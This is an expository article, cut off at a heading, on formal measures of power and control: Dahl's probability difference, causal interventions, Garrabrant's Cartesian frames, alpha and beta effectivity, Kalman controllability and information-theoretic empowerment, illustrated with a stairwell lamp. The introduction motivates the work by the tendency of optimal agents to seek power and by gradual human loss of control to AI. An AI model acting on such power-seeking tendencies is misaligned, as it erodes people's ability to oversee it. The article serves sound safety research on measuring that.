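# Formal definitions of power and control, and how they depend on an agent's boundary

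## What a definition of power has to settle

A formal definition of power takes a mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings and returns either a number for how much the agent can bring about or a list of the outcomes it can reach. Political scientists were writing such definitions by the 1950s, with senators and presidents in mind. Researchers in robotics and information theory proposed their own in the 2000s, and work has since extended to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act by trial and reward. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give two reasons for wanting a measure now. First, optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, so recognising an AI system that is amassing power requires a way to measure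 it. Second, humans can lose control gradually through many small transfers to AI systems, and tracking that loss requires measuring how much control people still have.

The available definitions of power differ, and sometimes rank the same two situations in opposite orders. Many of the differences come from choices made before writing any formula. Describing those choices requires some vocabulary from decision theory, information theory and the theory of causation.

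### Agents, environments and rewards

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines agents and environments with very few assumptions. An *interface* is a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. The agent and environment take turns, starting with an action from the agent and then an observation from the environment, and the record of the exchange so far is a *history*. The environment is a function that gives the probabilities of the next observation for every history ending in an action. The agent is a function that gives the probabilities of the next action for every history ending in an observation. Most authors call this second function a *policy*, so in this setting an agent is its policy.

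Abel and colleagues point out that the two definitions are symmetric, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Whoever builds the model decides which side makes the choices, because the mathematics does not determine it. A common convention in reinforcement learning treats everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, however well the agent understands it. Under this convention, even a robot's own motors usually count as part of the environment.

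Many results need more structure than this, and a *Markov decision process* (MDP) supplies it. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the next state $s'$ follows with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The earlier past makes no further difference, which means that the state has to record everything about the past that matters for the future. Goals enter as a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, and since that sum may run forever, later rewards count for less:

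$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the agent looks. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and to 2 when $\gamma$ is 0.5. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state.

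### Information in bits

Information theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, measures uncertainty by *entropy*. For a variable $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. *Mutual information* is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears, on average, when the other becomes known:

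$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If the friend errs at random one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the call conveys 0.53. If the friend ignores the coin and calls at random, the call conveys nothing. A friend who always lies still conveys the full bit, since a listener who knows this can reverse the call.

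The liar shows that mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related, regardless of which value goes with which. This matters a good deal for measuring power. Mutual information is also symmetric. The call carries as much information about the coin as the coin does about the call, so mutual information alone can't show which caused which. One well-known measure of power is based on *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output over all ways of choosing the input, with the agent's actions as the input.

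### Observing and intervening

One of the earliest formal measures of power dates from 1957, when the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, started from the idea that A has power over B insofar as A can obtain from B some act that B would not have performed anyway. Let $p_1$ be the probability of B's response if A does a certain thing, and $p_2$ its probability if A does not. The amount of A's power is then

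$$M = p_1 - p_2.$$

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail him, so $M$, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. When $M$ is zero, B's response is statistically independent of A's action, which Dahl counts as no power.

Dahl set aside the question of whether power is a kind of causation, but it arose again when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by comparing how the Senate decided when each of them voted for or against a measure. A senator who took no position in advance and always voted as he expected the majority to vote could top such a ranking, even though the Senate would have power over him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. He proposed solving it with observations of what senators did before the roll call, but admitted that such data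 hardly exist.

Causal graphs give a more general way to draw the distinction. They have a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, which removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. If an intervention makes the chameleon vote the other way, the Senate's decision stays the same unless the vote was nearly tied.

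MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of a Mr Jones, who decides whether to run a sprinkler that makes his grass greener. Suppose he waters only in dry weeks. The grass may then be browner in the weeks when the sprinkler ran, because drought caused both the watering and the browning, even though the watering itself made the grass greener. The probability of green grass given that the sprinkler *is* on therefore differs from the probability given that someone *turns* it on, which causal theorists write as $P(\text{green} \mid do(\text{on}))$. Power concerns what an agent's choices bring about, so the probability under intervention is the relevant one.

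An intervention can also change the rule that determines a variable. Jones can adapt his watering habits if someone replaces his lawn with a grass that needs less water, but not if someone alters the colour of the grass after he has settled how he will water. MacDermott and colleagues treat this capacity to adapt as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent, ahead of having options and having effects.

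### Choices that come before the formula

Power may be something an agent holds or something it exercises. Dahl's wording fits power that is successfully exercised. The sociologist Steven Lukes once argued against defining power as a capacity but later called it "a potentiality, not an actuality", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts. People ordinarily talk about abilities this way too, saying that a person can raise her arm even while it hangs at her side. Formal measures that maximise over all policies also treat power as something held, because they score a situation by the best use anyone could make of the interface, whatever the agent does. A drawback is that options the agent would never take may count in full.

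Held power can be a specific ability or a general one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) contrasts a tennis player at the service line, who has the specific ability to serve, with an equally good player miles from any court and without a racquet, who has only the general ability. A measure computed from the present state of an MDP captures the specific ability. How much of the general ability it also captures depends on its horizon, since a player who cannot serve in the next minute may be able to by the afternoon.

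A definition must also choose between influence and successful steering. Success alone is too weak a test. Someone who rolls a six was in one sense able to roll it, but had no control over the die. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss the view that, in politics, getting what one wants without trying is luck and should not count as power. Influence alone is also too weak a test. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface rewired so that every goal a person might pursue produces the wrong outcome. An example would be a television remote with its buttons scrambled so that each one selects the wrong channel. The viewer's wish still determines the channel, and an observer who knew the wiring could infer the wish from the channel. The mutual information between wish and channel is therefore as high as before, even though the viewer never gets the right channel.

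The owner of the scrambled remote cannot steer the television while relying on the old labels, but can once they learn the new layout, with no change to the hardware. A measure of successful steering therefore has to account for what the agent knows or how it behaves, and it has to specify which goals count. A measure of influence doesn't need goals, which makes it easier to apply but is also why it cannot detect the scrambling.

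Political theorists also disagree about how power *to* do something relates to power *over* someone. Max Weber and Dahl defined power over others, while Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to some future apparent good. Some later theorists treat power over others as a special case of power to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on them, but Hanna Pitkin and others hold that the two are different concepts. In a model with one agent and one environment, power over others is a special case, because other people are part of the environment and their conduct is one more variable for the agent to affect.

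A definition of power also has to set a standard of success. Dahl's $M$ compares probabilities. William Riker's 1964 article *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes a rival idea, that power is the ability to restrict outcomes, so a person whose actions cannot narrow the range of what may happen has no control over the future. Read strictly, restriction is all or nothing. A precaution that makes a fire ten times rarer without ruling it out restricts no outcome, though $M$ would reflect the difference. Comparing probabilities also requires a view of how likely the environment is to do each thing, whereas showing that an outcome is ruled out requires only a list of what the environment might do. Weber's definition, the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance, combines elements of both standards.

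Measuring power with a single number also requires a way to add up unlike effects. Dahl compared his ability to bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with the New Haven police's ability to stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought there was no answer to who had more power, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. Later measures do combine such things, for example by counting distinguishable outcomes or averaging over many possible goals, but each method depends on a substantive assumption about what matters.

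All of this assumes that we know where the agent ends. MacDermott and colleagues note that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be able to walk around his garden. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every attribution of agency depends on a chosen frame of this kind. Other researchers look for the agent's boundary in the statistics of the system, for example in a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system independent of the outside.

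### The stairwell lamp

A stairwell lamp has two switches, one at the bottom and one at the top, and is lit when exactly one of them is up. Flipping either switch therefore always changes whether the lamp is lit. The agent sets the bottom switch, and something else sets the top one. As an MDP, this has only four states, one for each combination of switch positions. Even so, it is hard to say whether the agent controls the lamp unless we specify more.

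Suppose first that a fair coin sets the top switch every evening and the agent cannot see the result. Whatever the agent does, the lamp is lit with probability one half. Dahl's $M$ is zero, and the position of the bottom switch carries no information about the lamp. Yet every evening the lamp would have been in the other state had the agent chosen differently, so the agent affects the lamp each time but cannot choose which state it ends up in.

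Suppose the agent now sees the top switch before it acts. It can light the lamp by setting its own switch opposite to the top one, or keep it dark by setting the two level. This control is hard to find in the data. If the agent always wants light, a year's record shows the bottom switch up about half the time and the lamp lit every evening, with no association between them. An intervention that forces the bottom switch up doesn't reveal the control either. The coin still puts the top switch up half the time, so the lamp is lit half the time, just as it would be if the bottom switch were forced down. The control shows up only when we replace the agent's whole policy, because the lamp is always lit under "set mine opposite" and always dark under "set mine level".

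If the top switch is stuck in one position, the bottom switch alone determines whether the lamp is on. An agent that knows the position has full control even without seeing the lamp. An agent that does not know it has just as much influence but may get the wrong result on the first evening. After seeing the lamp once, it can work out the position and get the right result from then on. If a new coin toss set the top switch every night, seeing the lamp one night would not help the agent on the next.

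The answer changes again if the neighbour at the top switch is hostile, and it then depends on who moves last and what they can see. A neighbour who sees the bottom switch and moves last can keep the stairwell dark forever. If the agent sees the top switch and moves last, the neighbour's hostility makes no difference. When neither sees the other's switch, the agent can't guarantee light or darkness, but it can secure an even chance of light by tossing a coin, whatever the neighbour does.

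An agent can have power over its neighbour without having power over the lamp, even if the neighbour is not hostile. If the neighbour copies whatever position the agent chooses, the agent has complete power over the neighbour by Dahl's measure, with $M$ equal to 1, but none over the lamp, which stays dark. If the neighbour always does the opposite, the lamp stays lit, and an agent who likes a bright stairwell gets what it wants every evening by luck.

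Finally, the two switch-holders may count as one agent, such as a household. The household sets both switches, so it can have the lamp lit or dark without seeing anything, provided its members can agree on a plan beforehand. The boundary can also move inwards, so that the hand on the bottom switch belongs to the environment. If that hand slips one time in ten, an agent that sees the top switch can probably light the lamp but can no longer guarantee it.

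## Control as what an agent can guarantee

Under some definitions, an agent controls an outcome if it can guarantee that the outcome happens, and can also guarantee that it does not, whatever everything else does. An agent whose hand slips one time in ten therefore does not control the stairwell lamp. Applying these definitions requires no probabilities or goals, only a list of the agent's possible actions, a list of what the environment might do, and the result of each combination.

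### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, built a theory of agency on such lists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. A *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds $W$ is a triple

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W.$$

Here $A$ contains the agent's options, $E$ contains the environment's options, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results when the agent takes $a$ and the environment takes $e$. A finite frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and worlds as entries. An option may be a single action or a whole policy, and a world may be a complete history or a rough summary of one.

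A property of the world is a subset $S$ of $W$, namely the worlds in which the property holds. Garrabrant defines three collections of properties:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Ensure}(C)&=\{S\subseteq W\mid \exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E:\ a\cdot e\in S\}\\
\mathrm{Prevent}(C)&=\{S\subseteq W\mid \exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E:\ a\cdot e\notin S\}\\
\mathrm{Ctrl}(C)&=\mathrm{Ensure}(C)\cap\mathrm{Prevent}(C)
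\end{aligned}$$

The agent can ensure $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$, and can prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it. It controls $S$ if the table has both kinds of row.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version of the theory for philosophers, describes a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. The seaside road is slow in rain and has a view only in sunshine, while the highway is always fast and never scenic. She then discovers a country road that is fast and scenic in any weather. The entries show how much she likes each result.

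| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Countryside road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With only the first two roads, the driver controls nothing. Both rows contain a 5, so every property she can ensure includes 5 and every property she can prevent excludes it. She can guarantee a 5 by taking the highway, but she can't guarantee an outcome other than 5. With the countryside road she can, so the outcome 5 becomes controllable. In the full table she controls exactly those properties that include one of 5 and 6 but not the other. These include "at least 6" but not 7 on its own, which depends on the sun.

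The new road gave the driver control over an outcome she could already bring about. She would also control nothing if the countryside road were her only road, so combining two situations without control can create control. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a post in the online series that sets out the theory, originally included the contrary claim that an agent who may choose which of two frames to play in controls only what it could control in one or the other. The author deleted the claim after a reader posted a counterexample.

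What an agent controls also depends on how finely $W$ divides the world. The numbers in the driver's table leave out which road she took. If the worlds in $W$ included her choice of road, "she took the highway" would be controllable with just two roads.

### What an agent can observe

Most models of agents give them inputs, such as sensor readings, and outputs, such as motor commands. A Cartesian frame has neither. Controllable properties take the place of outputs, and the place of inputs goes to properties that the agent can make its conduct depend on. For two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, let $\mathrm{if}(S,a_0,a_1)$ be the set of options that carry out the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$, otherwise do $a_1$". An option $a$ belongs to it when, for every $e$ in $E$,

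$$a\cdot e\in S\ \Rightarrow\ a\cdot e=a_0\cdot e\qquad\text{and}\qquad a\cdot e\notin S\ \Rightarrow\ a\cdot e=a_1\cdot e.$$

A property is *observable* if the agent has an option of this kind for every pair:

$$\mathrm{Obs}(C)=\{S\subseteq W\mid \forall a_0,a_1\in A\ \exists a\in A:\ a\in \mathrm{if}(S,a_0,a_1)\}.$$

In Garrabrant's example, an agent may carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny, which gives four possible worlds. If the agent decides without looking outside, it has two options, carrying the umbrella or not. It controls whether it carries the umbrella and observes only the two trivial properties, the one that holds in every world and the one that holds in none. If it looks first, it gains two more options, carrying the umbrella only in rain or only in sunshine. It can then also observe whether it is raining and control whether it has the umbrella exactly when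 it rains.

In neither case does the agent both observe and control the same property, and Garrabrant proves that this holds in general. If $E$ is not empty, then

$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C)\cap\mathrm{Obs}(C)=\varnothing.$$

Suppose for contradiction that some $S$ is both controllable and observable, and pick any $e$ in $E$. Because the agent can prevent $S$, it has an option $a_0$ with $a_0\cdot e\notin S$. Because it can ensure $S$, it has an option $a_1$ with $a_1\cdot e\in S$. Because it can observe $S$, it has an option $a$ in $\mathrm{if}(S,a_0,a_1)$. If $a\cdot e$ is in $S$, then it equals $a_0\cdot e$, which is not in $S$. If $a\cdot e$ is not in $S$, then it equals $a_1\cdot e$, which is in $S$. Both cases are contradictory, so no such $S$ exists.

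The theorem needs the condition on $E$. If the environment had no options, every statement that begins "for all $e$" would be vacuously true, so an agent with at least one option would control and observe everything.

The proof uses a single column that has entries both inside and outside $S$. An observable property therefore can't have such a column, so the environment alone must determine whether the property holds. This condition is necessary for observability but not sufficient, since an agent that doesn't look outside can't observe the rain even though the weather alone determines whether it rains. A companion theorem covers properties that the agent can ensure but perhaps not prevent. It shows that an agent can both observe and ensure a property only if the property holds in every world in the table.

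Inputs and outputs can never overlap, even though a person at a thermostat both reads the temperature and sets it. The person reads the temperature now and sets the temperature an hour from now, which is a different property of the same history. If someone could respond to the very temperature that their response determines, they could adopt the policy of making the room warm if and only if it is cold, which is a contradiction. The theorem thus suggests an order in time, with observable facts before controllable ones, although the definition of a frame does not include time.

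"Observable" also means something narrower here than "known". A bystander with only one option observes every property, because any conditional policy amounts to taking that option. If the bystander gains a second option but cannot choose between the two based on the weather, they stop observing the rain. An agent that determines everything by itself observes only the trivial properties.

### Comparing two agents

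Two agents may face different tables over the same worlds, and we may want to know whether one is at least as strong as the other. Garrabrant compares frames $C=(A,E,\cdot)$ and $D=(B,F,\star)$ by means of *morphisms*. A morphism from $C$ to $D$ is a pair of functions $g:A\to B$ and $h:F\to E$ such that

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f\qquad\text{for all } a\in A,\ f\in F.$$

The functions run in opposite directions. $h$ translates anything $D$'s environment does into something $C$'s environment could do, and $g$ translates any plan of $C$'s agent into an option for $D$'s agent. The equation requires the same world to result either way.

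It follows that $D$'s agent can ensure everything that $C$'s agent can. If $a$ ensures $S$ in $C$, then $a\cdot e$ is in $S$ for every $e$, including every $h(f)$. So $g(a)\star f=a\cdot h(f)$ is in $S$ for every $f$, and $g(a)$ ensures $S$ in $D$. The same argument works for preventing, and so for controlling. In the driver's case, matching each road and each kind of weather with itself gives a morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame. There is no morphism in the other direction, because no entry in the smaller table is a 6.

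Ensuring a property is a special case of this comparison. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a reference list for the series, includes a frame $1_S$ whose agent has one option and whose environment may pick any world in $S$. This agent can't influence which world results, but $S$ is guaranteed to hold. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* proves that an agent can ensure $S$ exactly when there is a morphism from $1_S$ to its frame, which means the agent is at least as well placed as the agent of $1_S$.

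However, an agent can have all of another agent's guarantees and more without there being a morphism from the other agent's frame to its own. An agent that sets the bottom switch of the stairwell lamp without seeing the top one can ensure only that the lamp will be either lit or dark. Someone who merely watches a lamp that never goes out can ensure this too, and can also ensure light. Yet there is no morphism from the switch-holder's frame to the watcher's, because that would require a position of the top switch that gives light for both positions of the bottom switch.

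Many pairs of agents are also incomparable. If one person controls the lamp in the hall and another controls the lamp in the cellar, neither person's frame has a morphism to the other's, so the theory gives no way to rank them. Dahl likewise concluded that the professor and the New Haven police were incomparable.

### Who has to move first

Game theorists had separated two kinds of guarantee decades before Garrabrant. They describe power with *effectivity functions*, which list the sets of outcomes that each player or coalition of players can bring about. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, called a coalition alpha-effective if a single strategy works against everything the others might do, and beta-effective if for everything the others might do, some strategy works. For a property $S$ in a Cartesian frame, the two conditions differ only in the order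 of the quantifiers:

$$\text{alpha: }\ \exists a\ \forall e:\ a\cdot e\in S\qquad\qquad \text{beta: }\ \forall e\ \exists a:\ a\cdot e\in S.$$

Alpha-effectiveness is the same as being able to ensure $S$, and it implies beta-effectiveness. Beta-effectiveness means that every column contains at least one entry in $S$. The agent lacks it exactly when some column lies wholly outside $S$, which means the environment has an option that blocks $S$ whatever the agent does.

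The lamp separates the two.

| | Top switch up | Top switch down |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom up | Dark | Lit |
| Bottom down | Lit | Dark |
| Opposite to the top | Lit | Lit |
| Level with the top | Dark | Dark |

An agent that can't see the top switch has only the first two rows. Each row contains a lit and a dark entry, so the agent is alpha-effective for neither light nor darkness. Each column also contains a lit and a dark entry, so the agent is beta-effective for both. This formalizes the earlier distinction between affecting the lamp and choosing its state.

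Once its policies can depend on the top switch, the agent has all four rows. "Opposite" ensures light and "level" ensures darkness, so the agent has full control of the lamp. In any frame, if every $e$ has an option that works against it, then the policy that picks such an option for each $e$ works against all of them. Seeing the environment's move therefore turns beta-effectiveness into alpha-effectiveness.

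If the neighbour at the top switch sees the bottom one instead, "copy the bottom switch" becomes one of the environment's options. This adds a column in which the light is off whatever the agent does, so a blind agent is no longer even beta-effective for light.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) develops a logic in which agents move in a stated order and know the choices of those before them. In one example, an agent cannot force a win when everyone moves at once, but can if it responds to one particular opponent's choice. If a coalition's members get to respond to more of their opponents, the coalition can still force everything it could before. For any fixed order of moves, either the coalition can force a given property or its opponents can force the opposite. When agents move simultaneously, it can happen that neither side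 can force anything, as in the lamp example with two blind players.

The first of these facts is consistent with economic models in which a leader gains an advantage by committing first. The leader in those models benefits because the follower responds in its own interest, whereas a guarantee has to hold however the follower responds.

Aumann's own definitions concern expected payoffs and allow players to randomise, which changes the result for two players. Suppose the agent puts its switch up with probability $p$ and the neighbour with probability $q$. The probability of light is then

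$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q.$$

If $p$ is one half, this equals one half for every $q$, so the agent can guarantee an even chance of light. If $q$ is one half, no choice of $p$ gives a better chance. The alpha and beta conditions therefore both give one half, and Aumann notes that they coincide in all two-player games by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Seeing where the top switch has actually landed would still help the agent more than knowing $q$.

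With three players, the two conditions can differ even when players randomise. In Aumann's example, two players act together against a third. For each strategy of the third player, the pair has a joint strategy that gives both members an expected payoff of at least zero, but no single joint strategy does this against every strategy the third player could choose. Aumann thought beta-effectiveness might eventually prove the more significant concept. He had found that when the same players repeat a game endlessly, the payoffs that no coalition can profitably disrupt are exactly those stable under the beta definition.

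Whether alpha and beta agree also affects whether players who don't randomise have a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither player would gain by changing alone. A table of outcomes for two players may have an equilibrium for some preferences and not for others. *Solvability of Two-Player Game Forms with Infinite Sets of Strategies* starts from the result that a finite table has one for every possible pair of preferences if and only if alpha and beta agree throughout it. They disagree for the blind lamp, which has no equilibrium when one player wants light and the other darkness, because whoever is disappointed would gain by flipping their switch.

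### What a list of guarantees leaves out

An agent that can ensure a property can also ensure every weaker property that follows from it. For example, someone who can ensure light can trivially ensure "light or darkness". *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) shows how this can hide a difference between two games. In both, robots $a$ and $b$ send simultaneous commands to a warehouse gate. Robot $a$ has authority and can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to $b$. Delegation works in one game, but in the other it is broken and the gate closes whenever $a$ delegates.

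Each robot can guarantee the same outcomes in both scenarios, and so can the pair. Robot $a$ can ensure either outcome, that the gate opens or that it closes, and $b$ can ensure neither. Chen and colleagues therefore also list *actual powers*, the exact set of outcomes that each action leaves possible. In the first scenario, but not the second, $a$ has an action that leaves both outcomes possible and lets $b$ decide.

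Agent $b$ loses its influence, since its command no longer ever makes a difference. But $b$'s list is the same in both scenarios, even for actual powers, because none of its commands settles the gate's position in either one. Only $a$'s list differs. An agent can thus lose all its influence without any change in what it can guarantee, if it had that influence only because another agent allowed it.

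Defining control as what an agent can guarantee also fails to account for the scrambled television remote, whose user no longer knows which button does what. A property is ensurable if a suitable row exists, whether or not the agent knows which row it is. Shuffling the button labels doesn't change which rows are in the table, so the agent's controllables stay the same.

A frame can instead represent the agent's ignorance in its columns. If the top switch of the lamp is stuck, a table of what can actually happen has one column, and the agent controls the lamp. A table of what could happen as far as the agent knows has two columns, and a blind agent controls nothing. Whoever builds the frame has to choose which kind of possibility the columns represent.

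### Control with nothing in the way

Engineers use "controllable" for a different property. As IEEE's *Controllability* explains, a system is controllable if a suitable input can drive it from any initial state to any desired final state in finite time, a notion that Rudolf Kalman formalised in 1960. The simplest case is a linear system,

$$x_{t+1}=Mx_t+Nu_t,$$

where $x_t$ lists $n$ state variables, $u_t$ is the input, and the matrices $M$ and $N$ are known. Starting from zero, the state after $n$ steps is

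$$x_n=M^{n-1}Nu_0+\dots+MNu_{n-2}+Nu_{n-1}.$$

The reachable states are therefore the linear combinations of the columns of $N, MN,\dots,M^{n-1}N$, and further steps add no new states. The system is controllable if these combinations fill the whole $n$-dimensional space.

At each step, the position of a cart on a track changes by its current velocity, and its velocity changes by the push it receives. If the cart starts at rest at position 0, pushes of $u_0$ and then $u_1$ bring it to position $u_0$ with velocity $u_0+u_1$. Every combination of position and velocity can be reached this way, so the cart is controllable. For example, a push of 3 followed by one of −3 leaves it at rest at position 3.

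If an unpredictable gust of wind now adds 1 to the velocity or subtracts 1 from it at each step, the same pushes bring the cart to position 2 or 4, and no choice of pushes guarantees a stop at 3. Kalman's definition leaves out such disturbances, and Gilbert (1963), an early study of controllability, explicitly excluded them. Without disturbances, the environment in the frame has only one option, so the table has a single column. Alpha and beta then coincide, and the agent can ensure any world in the table.

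Kalman's notion is easier to satisfy than Garrabrant's because nothing opposes the agent, but harder because every state must be reachable from every other. For example, the driver with three roads controls several properties but cannot bring about a 7 when it rains.

The engineering term "observable" also differs from Garrabrant's. Engineers call a system observable if its outputs reveal what state it was in. Kalman (1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of it that is both completely controllable and completely observable, so the two properties can coexist there, although they exclude each other in a frame. For example, someone who records the cart's position at two successive steps can work out where it started and how fast it was moving, and can then send it wherever they like. The properties are compatible because the person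 observes the cart's starting state and controls its later, final state.

### When almost nothing is certain

A serious objection to counting only guarantees is that agents in the real world can guarantee hardly anything. In a third version of Garrabrant's umbrella example, a meteor may strike before the agent comes into existence. This possibility adds a column to the table with the same world in every row. The agent can't prevent any property that includes this world or ensure any property that excludes it, so it controls nothing. One such column has this effect however many other columns the table has. By this standard, nobody controls whether they will carry an umbrella tomorrow, because anyone might die overnight.

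One reply is to state the assumption under which the agent has control. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation that deletes chosen columns from a frame. If we assume there is no meteor, the agent that looks outside regains control over its umbrella. This fits how people talk about control, but a frame either includes a possibility or leaves it out, and the theory has no rule for when one is remote enough to delete.

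Probabilities offer a more gradual reply. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, extends frames to several agents and defines a property as *manageable* if some option of the agent makes it true with at least a chosen probability $\theta$, whatever the environment does. In a frame whose entries are uncertain, this becomes

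$$\exists a\ \forall e:\ P(S\mid a,e)\ge\theta.$$

The condition handles the slipping hand well. An agent that sees the top switch can secure light with probability 0.9, and darkness too. It does not handle the meteor, because in that column the probability of carrying an umbrella is zero. For that we need to average over the columns as well, with a probability $\mu(e)$ for each:

$$\exists a:\ \sum_{e}\mu(e)\,P(S\mid a,e)\ge\theta.$$

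Garrabrant and colleagues left such probabilities to future work. With them, if the meteor has one chance in a million, the umbrella is under the agent's control at any $\theta$ up to 0.999999. A blind agent at the lamp also gains some control. If the top switch is up on 80% of evenings, the agent gets light with probability 0.8 by keeping its own switch down, and darkness with probability 0.8 by keeping it up.

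With a fair coin at the top switch, the blind agent meets a threshold of one half for both light and darkness, even though its choice doesn't change the odds. A threshold above one half excludes this case. If one option makes $S$ true with probability at least $\theta$ and another makes it false with probability at least $\theta$, then the probability of $S$ is at least $2\theta-1$ higher under the first option than under the second. At a threshold of 0.8, the difference is at least 0.6, which is the value of Dahl's $M$ for the lamp with the 80% switch.

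Strict control has some advantages over probabilistic control. A plan of ten guaranteed steps is guaranteed to succeed, but ten independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.99 all succeed only about 90% of the time. The average over columns is also only as reliable as $\mu$. A neighbour who has left the top switch up on 80% of evenings may stop doing so after learning that someone relies on it, and the average would no longer apply.

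An analysis can combine the two approaches by averaging over the parts of the environment that are indifferent to the agent and assuming the worst case for those that may oppose it. For the lamp, it would average over slips of the agent's hand and assume the neighbour does whatever most hinders the agent.

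## Empowerment, or influence measured in bits

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. It doesn't depend on goals or a threshold of success. Noise lowers it gradually, whereas a single bad column destroys a guarantee. But empowerment requires a probability for everything the environment might do, and it also counts influence that the agent has no way to direct, as in the stairwell lamp example below.

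### The capacity of an agent's channel

In information theory, a *channel* is a list of probabilities $P(y\mid x)$, one for each output $y$ given each input $x$. How much the output reveals about the input depends partly on the sender. Someone who sends the same input every time conveys nothing, however good the channel. Channel capacity is what the best sender could achieve:

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

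Shannon proved that, over many uses of a channel, a sender can convey nearly $C$ bits per use with as few errors as they like, but cannot convey more than $C$ bits per use that reliably.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), applied this idea to agents. The input is a sequence of $n$ actions that the agent fixes in advance, and the output is its observation after carrying them out. The agent's *n-step empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

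$$\mathcal E_n=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n).$$

Empowerment is meant to be a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or a robot. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Counting actions is a misleading way to measure options, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Empowerment instead uses channel capacity, which counts actions with identical effects as one and gives less weight to actions with unpredictable effects.

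Capacity has a direction, unlike mutual information. The maximum covers ways of acting that the agent may never adopt, so the probabilities must describe what would happen if someone set the actions from outside. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, therefore define the channel by interventions. Observed frequencies can replace interventions only if nothing influences both the action and the later observation, and the observation does not influence the action. In an example from Tsiokos (2026), *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, an external schedule determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. A model that mistakes the schedule for the agent's action gives 1 bit.

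### Counting the states within reach

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. As Salge and colleagues show, the reason is that each action sequence then leads to exactly one observation. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the observation, so $H(O\mid A)=0$ and $I(A;O)=H(O)$. The entropy of a variable with $N$ possible values is at most $\log_2 N$, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reachable observation and choosing among those sequences at random. Therefore

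$$\mathcal E_n=\log_2 N.$$

For example, take a robot on a large open grid that senses its own position. At each step, it can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. Five steps allow $5^5=3{,}125$ action sequences, but they end on only 61 different squares, so the robot's five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61\approx5.93$ bits. In a corner, it can reach only 21 squares, which gives 4.39 bits.

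This connects empowerment with guarantees, since an agent that nothing disturbs can ensure any world in its Cartesian frame. Empowerment is the number of those worlds on a logarithmic scale, where doubling the options adds 1 bit, whether from one to two or from 500 to 1,000.

### Adding noise

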